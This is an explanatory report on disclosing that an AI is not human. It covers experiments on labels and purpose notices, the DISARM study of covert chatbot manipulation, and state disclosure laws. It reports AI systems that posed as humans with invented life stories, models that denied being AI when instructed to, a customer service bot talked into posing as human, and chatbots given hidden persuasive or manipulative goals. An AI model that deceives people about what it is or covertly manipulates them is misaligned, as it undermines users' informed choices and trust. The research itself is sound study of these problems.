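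The case best illustrates deception. Readers gave weight to personal experiences that nobody had had, and an "AI" label would have removed that weight. It is a weaker example of faked public opinion, because the researchers were studying persuasion and 1,700 comments are few for a large forum. But a small team posted them without the moderators noticing, and a political campaign could do the same on a larger scale.

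The researchers' defense has some merit, because some questions about undisclosed AI are hard to study in people who know about it. *The Human-or-Machine Matter* asks whether it is ever ethical to keep people from finding out, such as when testing a system on someone who believes they are dealing with a human. Gressel and colleagues deceived their participants in this way, but those people had signed up for a study. The Reddit users had come to discuss their opinions and had not agreed to take part in any research.

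### Wanting to deal with a person

The fourth argument needs the fewest premises. People may choose, within limits, whom they deal with, and they can't make that choice if they don't know they are dealing with an AI. This argument doesn't depend on whether the AI is accurate or harmful, so the objection about good advice doesn't apply. For example, a client who wants a human on a crisis line doesn't have to show that a human would help more.

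In about a fifth of the 1,157 suspicious conversations in the crisis-line study, the client explicitly said they preferred a human. In two, the client preferred an AI. These clients were worried enough to raise the question, so the figures don't show what clients in general want. Disclosure would help both groups, since the two who preferred an AI also needed to know what they were talking to.

Walsh expects most online poker players to want to know whether an opponent is a bot, because a bot never tires and calculates odds very accurately. He would also like to know whether a human wrote what he is reading, because the answer would probably affect his emotional engagement with the text.

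Telling people they are dealing with an AI does little for their right to choose if they have no alternative. On a phone line with no human staff, a caller who hears "you are talking to an AI" can only accept the machine or hang up.

Refusing to deal with an AI can also hurt the person using it. Suppose Ana uses the agent because she writes poor English. If the clerk deletes every email that opens with "I am an AI assistant", Ana loses €120. Answering guests is also his job, so he has a weaker claim to refuse than someone in a crisis. The hotel could reasonably ask to hear from Ana herself before it pays, but it shouldn't ignore her complaint because an AI wrote it.

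### When a human sends what the AI wrote

Suppose Ana's agent drafts the email, and she glances at it for three seconds and presses send. The clerk's belief that a guest wrote to him is then at least partly true. Barata Mir argues that exchanges with additional human involvement should fall outside the EU's duty to disclose.

But he will also assume that Ana knows what the email says. If the agent threatened to dispute the charge with her card company and she didn't notice, he may spend an hour preparing for a dispute she never intended to start. The Reddit researchers also had a human check the comments, but the survivor was still invented. A human's approval makes disclosure less important only if she has read the text and is prepared to stand by it. That is probably enough for a refund request, but a friend who receives a letter of condolence may care whether Ana wrote it herself, even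 if she agrees with every word.

Even friends may mistake an AI for the person it imitates. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitates one of them, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues, acting as judges, chatted with both the system and the real author, and correctly picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, the system and a human friend both imitated the author, and the judges chose the system seven times. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance, so the study can't show that the system is as convincing as the real person. It does suggest that knowing someone well doesn't dependably protect against this mistake.

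Wellyanto and colleagues imagine an assistant that answers your emails as you would, "with recipients none the wiser". Their system also relied on old conversations, which include other people's messages. They note that when commercial assistants began connecting to such archives, the strongest public objection to one release was on behalf of conversation partners who had never agreed to it.

### Asking a chatbot whether it is human

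The case for disclosure is strongest when someone sincerely asks. A false answer is then a lie, not just a failure to correct an assumption. The user has also chosen when to ask, so she is unlikely to miss the answer or resent being reminded.

Gausen and colleagues propose that every conversational AI should, at a minimum, truthfully say that it is an AI when asked. They distinguish what a system is from the role it plays, so a chatbot could answer "Are you my girlfriend?" in character but would have to answer "Are you a human?" truthfully. This largely meets the objection that disclosure ruins roleplay, because the role stops only when the user asks to step outside it. They considered having users say a fixed safe phrase, such as "AI alert", but rejected the idea because inexperienced users wouldn't know the phrase and attackers could train a model to ignore it.

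Many people don't ask, though. *RealityTest* gave 784 people in 49 countries a description of a situation and the last message of a conversation, in text or speech, and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. People asked directly in only 31% of the responses. In others they asked a personal question ("Are you married?") or proposed a video call, and 37% of the responses contained no clear attempt to find out. Direct questions were less common in dating scenarios, probably because they could offend a real match. Someone who hears her daughter's cloned voice asking for ransom money may never consider that it could be a machine.

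People who do ask can't rely on the answer. When the same researchers asked direct questions of 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent, the rate at which models said they were AI ranged from 8% to 92%. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model. When the researchers added the instruction "Never say you are AI" for the models that had disclosed most often, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. A "no" is therefore very weak evidence that the speaker is human, although a "yes" is good evidence of an AI because few humans claim to be machines.

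Clients asked human counselors on the crisis line this question too. Most counselors reassured the client, but 182 steered the conversation back to the client's problem without answering. In 95 of those conversations, the client kept pressing, left or became frustrated.

Gausen and colleagues want developers to train the model to answer truthfully when asked if it is an AI, so that a company building on it can't turn this off with a one-sentence instruction. They tested a simpler fix, an instruction always to disclose when asked. Even with this instruction, the model disclosed less than 25% of the time when another instruction told it to hide that it was an AI.

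## What AI disclosure changes, and what disclosing purpose adds

The case for telling people they are dealing with an AI assumes that knowing this makes some difference to them. Researchers have been testing that assumption since at least 2019, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment a notice cut purchases by about four fifths, while in another a similar notice had no detectable effect on political opinions. Differences in what people knew before they saw the notice explain much of the apparent conflict.

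### Two experiments from 2019

In *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a real sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers were from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Some of the customers called by a chatbot learned this at the start of the call, some learned it later, and some never did.

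The chatbot sold as much as the company's proficient workers and four times as much as its inexperienced ones when it didn't identify itself. Purchases fell by about 80% when it identified itself at the start, so it then sold slightly less than the inexperienced workers.

Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and had much shorter calls. They thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, which Luo and colleagues attributed to prejudice because the chatbot was objectively competent. The effect was smaller among customers with experience of AI and when the disclosure came late. Late disclosure reduces the loss of sales because customers have already listened to the pitch as if a person were giving it.

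The lost sales were not necessarily bad. Purchases measure how well the company did, and some of these customers may not have wanted to discuss their money with a machine. The fourth argument for disclosure is that it protects such choices.

To test cooperation, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues recruited 698 people online to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for at least 50 rounds (*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, 2019). In each round, both players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They do well if both cooperate, but either player does even better by defecting while the other cooperates.

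About half of the participants played with a human and half with a bot. The researchers told some people in each group the truth about their partner and lied to the others, so some played with a human they believed to be a bot. This let the researchers separate the effect of how the partner played from that of what people believed the partner was.

The bot rewarded cooperation, tentatively forgave lapses and punished prolonged defection. People who played with it cooperated 46% of the time, compared with 41% for people who played with a human. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less with any partner they believed to be a bot, which was enough to cancel the bot's advantage. This belief made no significant difference in the first round, but it reduced cooperation in the second and third, whatever the partner had done so far. The effect persisted even after 50 rounds with a cooperative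 bot.

The researchers also disclosed the bot to another 190 people and advised them that, according to the data, players do better if they treat it as if it were human. These people behaved much like those who had received no advice.

A machine can't ask someone for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that people might agree in advance to a general policy allowing this, much as orchestras began auditioning musicians behind a screen. The comparison is a bit strained, because the jury knows the screen is there and because the screen protects musicians from discrimination, which the researchers agree is not a problem when the target is a machine. They also say hiding a bot is harder to justify than blind hiring.

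### When people can talk to the AI

The 2019 bot was an algorithm designed only to choose moves. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played a similar game with GPT-5.2, a language model that some of them could chat with. The instructions told everyone who played with the AI what it was. People who couldn't chat cooperated in 49% of rounds. Those who could exchange messages once, before the first round, cooperated in 84%. Chatting before every round added less than a percentage point.

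The payoffs help to explain why one conversation was enough. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 37, and the cooperator got nothing. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so at any point players could expect four more rounds on average. Suppose your partner will cooperate until you defect and then defect for the rest of the game. By defecting now you gain 7 points, but you lose 13 in each later round, or 52 on average. More generally, if $\delta$ is the chance of another round, cooperation pays as long as

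$$7 \leq 13 \times \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{which means} \quad \delta \geq 0.35.$$

So it is in your interest to cooperate with such a partner, but to defect if you expect your partner to defect. The best choice depends on what each player expects of the other, and people can settle that by talking. Even when nobody could chat, the AI opened with cooperation nearly every time, but only 50% to 65% of the people facing it did. They had been told that their partner was an AI, but not how it would play.

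Anwar and Georgalos also ran a version in which two people played each other and chatted before every round. Participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, but the difference was borderline significant and had faded by the last three games. They tended to cooperate unconditionally with the AI and to reciprocate with another person.

These results suggest that disclosure doesn't have to bring the penalty found in 2019. They don't show that disclosure has no negative effect, because nobody played with the AI while believing it was human. No human pairs played without chat either, so we can't tell whether the AI would have faced a penalty without conversation. The jump from 49% to 84% may also partly reflect a difference between universities, because the students without chat played in Birmingham and those with one chat played in Lancaster. The researchers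 don't expect the location to matter, and the jump is probably too large for it to be the whole explanation.

People may also trust AI more than they used to. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an advisor and then answered again. They trusted AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time. The difference doesn't measure the effect of a label, because the AI may have argued better.

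### Labels on persuasive messages

Early studies of AI labels on persuasive messages had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people found the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another, people rated an AI source as less competent but were just as willing to use or share its advice. In a third, the label made little difference when the messages matched the reader's personality.

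Some of these studies asked people how persuasive a message was, which is different from measuring whether it persuaded them. Someone can rate an argument lower because an AI wrote it and still be persuaded by it.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had participants read a message about a policy. The message was labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human, or unlabeled. The messages moved participants' views of the policy by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far participants' views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

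The same seems to be true of conversations. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) studied dialogues in which a language model argued people out of conspiracy theories. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the dialogues were about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

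Rauchfleisch and Jungherr then ran the most direct test so far of whether a different kind of notice would have more effect. They recruited 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's duty to disclose AI systems began to apply. Each person rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, chatted with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and then rated their support again. Participants had to complete at least two rounds of chat and could continue for up to six.

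The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Its instructions were to persuade people with evidence they were unlikely to know, and not to reveal that persuasion was its goal. These instructions came from an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, where they were the most effective of the prompts tested. The server running the chatbot received no information about which notice a person had seen, so the chatbot couldn't adapt to it.

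| Group | Card shown before the chat | Banner during the chat | Average shift toward the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice (509 people) | None | None | 12.6 points |
| AI label (494 people) | The European Commission's "AI generated" badge, and a statement that the conversation partner is an AI chatbot and not a person | "you are chatting with an AI chatbot" | 13.1 points |
| AI label and purpose (497 people) | The same, plus the position the chatbot would argue for, its goal of changing the reader's opinion, its instruction to hide that goal, the opening part of its actual instructions, and the kinds of evidence it would use | "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" | 6.3 points |

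Nobody could click past the card in less than ten seconds. The AI label didn't reduce persuasion at all, but stating the purpose cut it roughly in half. Stating the purpose reduced estimated persuasion on all 60 policies, but these aren't 60 independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls the estimates for individual policies toward the average.

People who knew the purpose also argued back more. In the chat, 15.5% of them used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", about twice the share in the other groups. They rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. They didn't rush through the conversation, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice.

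They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot. They found its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for organizations that use them. The AI label alone had no such effect.

### How to show that a label does almost nothing

Gallegos and colleagues found no significant effect of labels. This could mean that the labels had no effect or that the experiment was too imprecise to detect one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to distinguish between these possibilities.

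An ordinary significance test assumes that the label has no effect and checks whether the data contradict that assumption, while an equivalence test starts by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter. Before collecting data, the researchers decided that an effect of 3.7 points or more in either direction would matter. They then had to reject both the claim that the label raises persuasion by at least that much and the claim that it lowers persuasion by at least that much.

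After adjusting for people's starting opinions and the policy they discussed, they estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a standard error of 1.23. The distance from each limit, measured in standard errors, is

$$\frac{0.06 + 3.7}{1.23} \approx 3.1 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{3.7 - 0.06}{1.23} \approx 3.0.$$

Both distances are well above the threshold of about 1.65 for the usual 5% level, so the researchers could reject both claims. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval, from −1.97 to 2.08 points, lies within the limits.

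So any effect of the label is probably smaller than about two points. Two points is about a sixth of the chatbot's total effect, and an effect that size might matter to a campaign that talks to millions of voters.

### What the participants already knew

At the end of the survey, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants who they thought they had talked to. In every group, including the one that saw no notice, 98% to 99% said an AI chatbot. Nearly a third of the people who saw no notice remembered seeing an AI label.

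This changes how much we can conclude from the label's failure. The average effect of a notice is roughly

$$\text{share of people who learn something from it} \times \text{effect on those people}.$$

If only 2% of people learned from the label that they were talking to an AI, the average shift would have fallen by only 0.02 × 12.6 ≈ 0.25 points, even if the label had completely stopped the chatbot from persuading those people. An experiment of this size can't detect so small a change. So Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed that labeling an obvious chatbot is close to useless, but their result leaves open whether people care when they discover that a supposed human is a machine. They make a similar reservation about AI content in social media feeds, where users may not know who or what produced a post.

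The label was easy to notice, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it, but 79.1% remembered the statement of purpose. In an exploratory analysis, the reduction was about 8.6 points among people who took in the statement of purpose, compared with just under 7 for the whole group.

The researchers list several other limits. They tested one model with one style of persuasion, on policies chosen because people's opinions about them were relatively easy to change. The effect might fade as people get used to such notices. And because participants had to chat, the experiment couldn't show how many people would have refused to talk to a chatbot that disclosed that its purpose was to change their minds.

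The statement of purpose also combined different pieces of information, including the chatbot's instruction to hide its goal. A campaign required to state its purpose would have little reason to give that instruction. If much of the effect came from revealing the concealment, an open statement of purpose would have a smaller effect than this experiment suggests.

A smaller shift in opinion also doesn't mean better judgment. The chatbot's claims could have been true or false, and people who resist all of them equally also resist the true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave similar instructions to GPT-4o in 2025, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions, so people had reason to be cautious but could still learn from many of the claims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that governments and other institutions could use chatbots to inform people, and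 that stating the purpose would make those chatbots less effective too.

### Exposing manipulation as it happens

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface called DISARM that points to the sentences in which a chatbot flatters or frightens someone, which a notice before the chat can't do. They tested it with 488 people in the United States who asked an AI for advice on a topic such as managing their money. The AI had secret instructions to push them toward something harmful, such as high-risk decisions, and could use any of 17 manipulative tactics.

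Half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. After the AI's third reply, the other half saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure in it as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click on the reply to see the manipulative phrase, how it might be influencing them and which hidden goal it might serve.

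On a scale from 0 to 100, people with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points toward the belief the AI was promoting, while people with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. People with DISARM also trusted the AI's intentions much less. Their willingness to act on its advice fell too, but not as much as their opinion of its ethics did.

Most people didn't confront the AI about what it was doing. They challenged its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages and carried on without any resistance in about 40%. So the tags seem to have worked mostly by changing how people read the replies, rather than by prompting them to argue with the AI.

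The AI chose its tactic and hidden goal in a plan before it wrote each reply, and DISARM took its tags from that plan. Smith and colleagues in effect used planning transparency to warn the user. But a real manipulator won't reveal its plan, so they also tried to detect manipulation from the text alone. Two of the researchers labeled 100 replies and agreed only moderately. A language model's labels agreed with theirs barely more often than chance, and the team gave up on this approach.

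The 78% is therefore what a nearly perfect detector might achieve against an AI with an explicitly harmful goal. It also isn't comparable with the halving that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found, because their chatbot relied on facts and evidence instead of emotional pressure. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so they couldn't leave early, which is often the safest response to a manipulative chatbot.

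### What a notice has to add

All of these results fit the idea that a disclosure matters only if it tells people something they didn't know. The customers in the sales experiment had good reason to think a person was calling, so the disclosure told them something new. The players in the 2019 game knew almost nothing about their partner except what the researchers told them. People in a chat window already knew they were talking to an AI, but they didn't know its purpose.

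Smith and colleagues saw the same pattern within their own project. In interviews, twelve people who had tried an early version said they noticed the AI's open manipulation without help, and the warnings added little. The researchers made the AI subtler for the main experiment and told everyone about the hidden goal at the end. On three of five measures, people who had used the ordinary window then lowered their opinion of the advice more than people who had seen the warnings did.

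But new information isn't always enough. Gallegos and colleagues' readers had no obvious way to know who had written the message, and they believed the label, but it made no difference. The information probably also has to bear on the decision. You can judge an argument for a policy by what it says, whoever wrote it, but when you buy a financial product over the phone or decide whether to cooperate, you depend on what the other party knows or will do next. Learning of a hidden purpose matters even for an argument, because it gives you a reason to ask what the argument leaves out.

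Nobody designed these experiments to test this explanation, and they differ in many other ways. It's also possible that people were prejudiced against machines in 2019 and have since got used to them. Luo and colleagues found that experience with AI softened the effect, which is some evidence for this. Repeating the sales calls today would help to show whether it's right.

The hotel clerk learns something new from "I am an AI assistant", but it may not matter much if he can ask a colleague whether the hot water was off. He has more reason to care who wrote the message if he has only the guest's word for it.

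### Purpose disclosure and political advertising

The longer card in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was a form of purpose disclosure because it described what the chatbot was supposed to achieve with people. Suppose the hotel answers complaints with an agent of its own and instructs it to offer guests a voucher before mentioning a refund. Ana can see she is chatting with an AI, but she probably assumes it is there to help her. One sentence disclosing that instruction would change how she reads the agent's first offer.

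The clerk needs this kind of disclosure much less, because an email asking for €120 makes its purpose plain. He would learn more from the instruction to accept half, but Ana is entitled to keep that to herself. So a duty to disclose purpose shouldn't require people to publish an agent's full instructions, though Rauchfleisch and Jungherr published part of them on their card. It would have to cover the goal, which the other person needs to know, but not the bargaining limits.

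Rauchfleisch and Jungherr take their model from the EU's rules on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900. A political advertisement must be recognizable as one and name its sponsor. If the sponsor used personal data to target it, viewers must also be able to learn the main targeting criteria and the logic behind them. The regulation doesn't cover AI chatbots, but it rests on the idea that people should know who is trying to influence them and how.

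A sponsor's name often reveals an advertisement's purpose, because people know what a political party wants. It reveals less about a chatbot, which can look like a neutral helper whoever pays for it. Telling Ana that she is chatting with the hotel's agent doesn't tell her about the vouchers. Disclosing whom an agent works for is therefore different from disclosing the agent's purpose.

### Relying on what the deployer admits

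The main objection to purpose disclosure is that it depends on the honesty of whoever deploys the AI. People can often work out that they are talking to a machine, but they can't see its instructions. A company could describe a sales agent as "helping you find the right product", which is vague enough to be true of almost anything.

Disclosing its purpose can also hurt a campaign. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the campaign that stated its purpose lost half of its influence and some of its reputation, while a campaign that showed only the AI label lost neither. Few campaigns will therefore disclose their purpose voluntarily. If only the honest ones do, people may assume that a chatbot without a notice has nothing to hide.

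Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the public statement with the instructions the company gave its AI, which is easier than judging whether a reasoning trace is faithful. The threat of an audit would at least make it risky for a company to lie outright.

Even a truthful notice can backfire. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that when advisers disclosed a conflict of interest, people sometimes gave the biased advice too much weight or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Neither of the new experiments found such an effect, but in both, the warning came from the researchers' interface rather than from the party trying to persuade.

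Auditing instructions also can't reveal a purpose that nobody wrote down. Smith and colleagues point out that models can steer people because of incentives introduced during training, without any malicious instruction. An auditor could find the sentence about vouchers in the hotel's instructions within minutes. But if the model had instead learned in training to talk guests out of complaining, the instructions would look harmless, and even the hotel might not know.

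## Disclosure laws in the United States and Asia since 2018

California's first disclosure law, passed in 2018, targeted people who hid a bot to cheat someone. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, whose users mostly know they are talking to software. Some of these laws require companies to remind users every few hours that they are talking to an AI, or to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. Legislators at first worried about fake accounts in elections, but now worried more about teenagers becoming attached to chatbots they know aren't human.

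### California's bot law of 2018

Under California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person breaks the law only if all four of these things are true:

1. They use a bot to communicate with someone in California online.
2. They intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
3. They do this in order to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
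4. They want to bring about a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot isn't liable. So the law doesn't require disclosure in general, but treats it as a defence.

The third condition is the hardest to prove, because it requires deception about the message's content as well as its author. If a bot called Jenny truthfully tells you the price of a vacuum cleaner, you are wrong about who Jenny is, but arguably not about anything she told you. If Jenny adds that she has used the vacuum cleaner for three years, the content is also false, because Jenny is a bot.

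Several cases from the debate about disclosure fall outside this law. The Reddit experiment used an invented rape survivor, but its comments weren't selling anything or seeking votes. Google Duplex phoned the hair salon, and the law applies only online, which it defines as on a public-facing website or application. A separate California rule requires a live human voice to introduce recordings played by automatic dialing machines, but that rule was written for prerecorded messages. Ana's agent would probably fall outside the bot law too, partly because her complaint about the hot water is true. Cooley's *California Regulates Online Bots* also quotes the law's definition of a bot as an automated account whose activity is all or substantially all "not the result of a person", and Ana writes most of her own email.

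A 2025 California bill, AB 410, would have removed most of these limits. Whatever a bot's purpose, the person using it would have had to disclose at first contact that it was a bot, make it answer truthfully when asked what it was, and keep it from misleading people about its identity. *AB 410 (Wilson)*, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes amendments that exempted bots with human oversight and bots that nobody could reasonably take for a person, such as cartoon characters in a game. The amendments would also have let the attorney general and local prosecutors sue for civil penalties, since the 2018 law had no express enforcement mechanism. The bill stalled in committee on 29 August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

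### Utah and Maine

Two smaller states passed broader consumer rules without California's conditions about intent. Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026) lists both as existing laws businesses must consider.

Utah's 2024 law requires a business that uses generative AI with consumers to say so if a consumer asks. A 2025 amendment limited this to clear and unambiguous requests. People in licensed occupations originally had to disclose their use of AI without being asked, but since the amendment they must do so only in high-risk exchanges, such as those involving medical or financial advice.

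This gives legal force to the minimum that Gausen and colleagues proposed, which is a truthful answer when someone sincerely asks whether they are dealing with an AI. It has the same weakness, because many people don't ask directly. For example, a customer who says "you sound a bit robotic" may not have made an unambiguous request.

Since September 2025, Maine has required businesses to clearly notify consumers when they use a chatbot in trade in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. The requirement applies even if the consumer doesn't ask. A prosecutor doesn't need to show that the business meant to deceive anyone or lied about its product, so even a truthful sales pitch from a chatbot that could pass for human would be illegal without a notice.

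### Companion chatbots and the three-hour reminder

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship with the user, whether or not anyone would otherwise be misled. *Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires the operator to tell users, at the beginning of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, that they aren't communicating with a human.

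The reminders do little to inform users, who already know they are talking to an AI. State assembly member Alex Bores gave another reason for them in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He said that people start to treat the AI like a human despite knowing what it is, and that a reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached. This reasoning doesn't depend on the reminder telling users anything new, but his claim about attachment needs its own evidence.

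The three-hour interval is also hard to measure. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out that the law doesn't define when one interaction ends and another begins. Suppose a woman chats with her AI companion from 6:00 to 8:00, stops for dinner, and chats again from 8:30 to 10:30. If this is one interaction, she should see a reminder at 9:00. If it is two, neither lasts three hours and the operator need not repeat the opening notice on the same day, so she could chat for four hours and see only one notice.

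California considered the same rule and then narrowed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* describes an early version of the bill that required a notice for all users at the start and every three hours. Technology trade groups opposed the bill. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires operators to notify adults only if a reasonable person "would be misled" into thinking the chatbot is human. It requires the three-hour reminder, which must also suggest a break, only for users the operator knows are minors.

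An adult who downloads an app called an AI companion will rarely be misled in this sense, so the operator may not have to notify her. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) advises companies to consider giving notice anyway, because the law doesn't explain how to apply the test and users can sue.

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve state companion bot laws by 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect, and the other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027. All twelve require some disclosure of the AI and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Most cover only chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship,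 but five states cover any bot that simulates human conversation. Every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots used for business purposes, so these laws usually would not cover the hotel's complaints bot.

The disclosure duty is now a small part of most of these twelve laws. Ten also protect minors, for example by limiting sexual content and features that encourage dependence. Several forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and Colorado extends this to other licensed professions, including dietitians and attorneys. Connecticut has the strictest rule, which forbids offering minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions.

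This shift happened partly because the cases that moved legislators weren't about people mistaking an AI for a human. In September 2026 California passed Adam's Law, which OpenAI publicly supported. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), his parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about the methods he used. Telling him again that ChatGPT was an AI would not have addressed this.

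Adam's Law replaces SB 243's duties toward minors, mostly from July 2027. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* lists many requirements, including periodic notices during long sessions and default limits of one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. With those limits on, a child would never use the chatbot long enough to see a three-hour reminder.

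| Law | What triggers it | Timing and reminders | Specific rules for minors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 bot law | Intent to mislead in order to sell or sway a vote | No fixed time; disclosure is a defence | None | None of its own |
| Utah, 2024 | A consumer asks, or a licensed professional uses AI in a high-risk exchange | On request, or at the start for professionals | None | Up to $2,500 per violation |
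| Maine, 2025 | A reasonable consumer may be misled | No fixed time | None | Remedies for unfair trade practices |
| New York, Article 47, 2025 | Any use of an AI companion | At the start and every three hours | None | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243, 2026 | A reasonable person would be misled, or the user is a known minor | Every three hours, for known minors only | Break reminders, limits on sexual content | Users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
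| California, Adam's Law, mostly July 2027 | A child uses a companion chatbot | Periodic notices in long sessions | Time limits, parental controls, measures against claiming to be human | Up to $5,000 per child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional; some private suits |
| California, AB 1609, January 2027 | A reasonable person is likely to be misled by a customer service bot | In the medium of the conversation | None | Up to $5,000, then $10,000 per violation |
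| New York, Article 48, January 2027 | An operator offers banned features without establishing that the user is an adult | No new notice | Bans on posing as human, flattery and other features | Up to $25,000 per violation |

### Notifying people and not pretending

AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2026, contains both a ban on pretending a chatbot is human and a separate duty to notify. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a large business may not represent that its customer service chatbot is a human, and it must disclose the chatbot if a reasonable person is likely to be misled.

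If a hotel chain's phone bot has a warm voice and never mentions that it is an AI, many callers will assume it is human, so the hotel has broken the duty to notify even though the bot never claimed to be human. If the hotel instead uses a chat window headed "AI assistant" and the bot tells a suspicious guest "No, I'm a real person", the heading may satisfy the duty to notify, but the answer still breaks the ban on claiming to be human.

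A company can comply with a duty to notify much more easily than with a ban, because it can put a fixed line at the top of the screen that the model can't remove. A ban has to hold for everything the model generates. The committee that examined AB 410 described how a WIRED reporter easily talked a Bland AI customer service bot into posing as human on a mock call from a dermatology office, even though the bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI.

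Adam's Law requires "reasonable measures" to prevent an AI companion from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion, so a single such claim doesn't necessarily violate the law. Washington's companion law requires providers to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, while several other states require this only for minors. Limiting the rule to minors allows a chatbot to play a human character for adults who want it to and aren't deceived.

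### The right to reach a human

From 1 January 2027, AB 1609 also requires businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let customers ask for a human during business hours. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or give her an appointment within one business day. Once she is connected, it must try not to keep her waiting for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total.

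Business groups opposed parts of the bill. In a May letter for a business coalition, CalChamber (2026) called the hold limits arbitrary and the $10,000 fines exceedingly high for isolated errors. It also asked legislators to clarify that companies needn't offer telephone service, to exclude lines used only between businesses, and to let an automated assistant deal with customers before they could ask for a person.

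The coalition got some of what it asked for. The final law excludes business-to-business lines and doesn't require companies without telephone support to add it, but it keeps the $10,000 fine for repeat violations and doesn't explicitly allow companies to make callers try a bot first. It also exempts hospitals' communications about care, appointments and billing, where some people might especially want a human.

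Other new California laws apply to content rather than conversations. National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) describes SB 1050, which requires advertisers to disclose prominent synthetic performers, and SB 1000, which revises an existing duty to embed hidden origin data in AI-made images, video and audio. That duty doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't help the clerk who reads an email from Ana's agent.

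### New York's ban on human-like features for minors

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, The Indian Express reported. It adds an Article 48 to the state's business law and leaves in place Article 47, which requires reminders every three hours.

New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not offer to minors, even with a notice that the chatbot is an AI. These include any output suggesting that the chatbot is "a real or fictional individual or character that is human", alive or able to feel human emotions. They also include flattery, personal opinions and the use of personal information the child gave more than twelve hours earlier.

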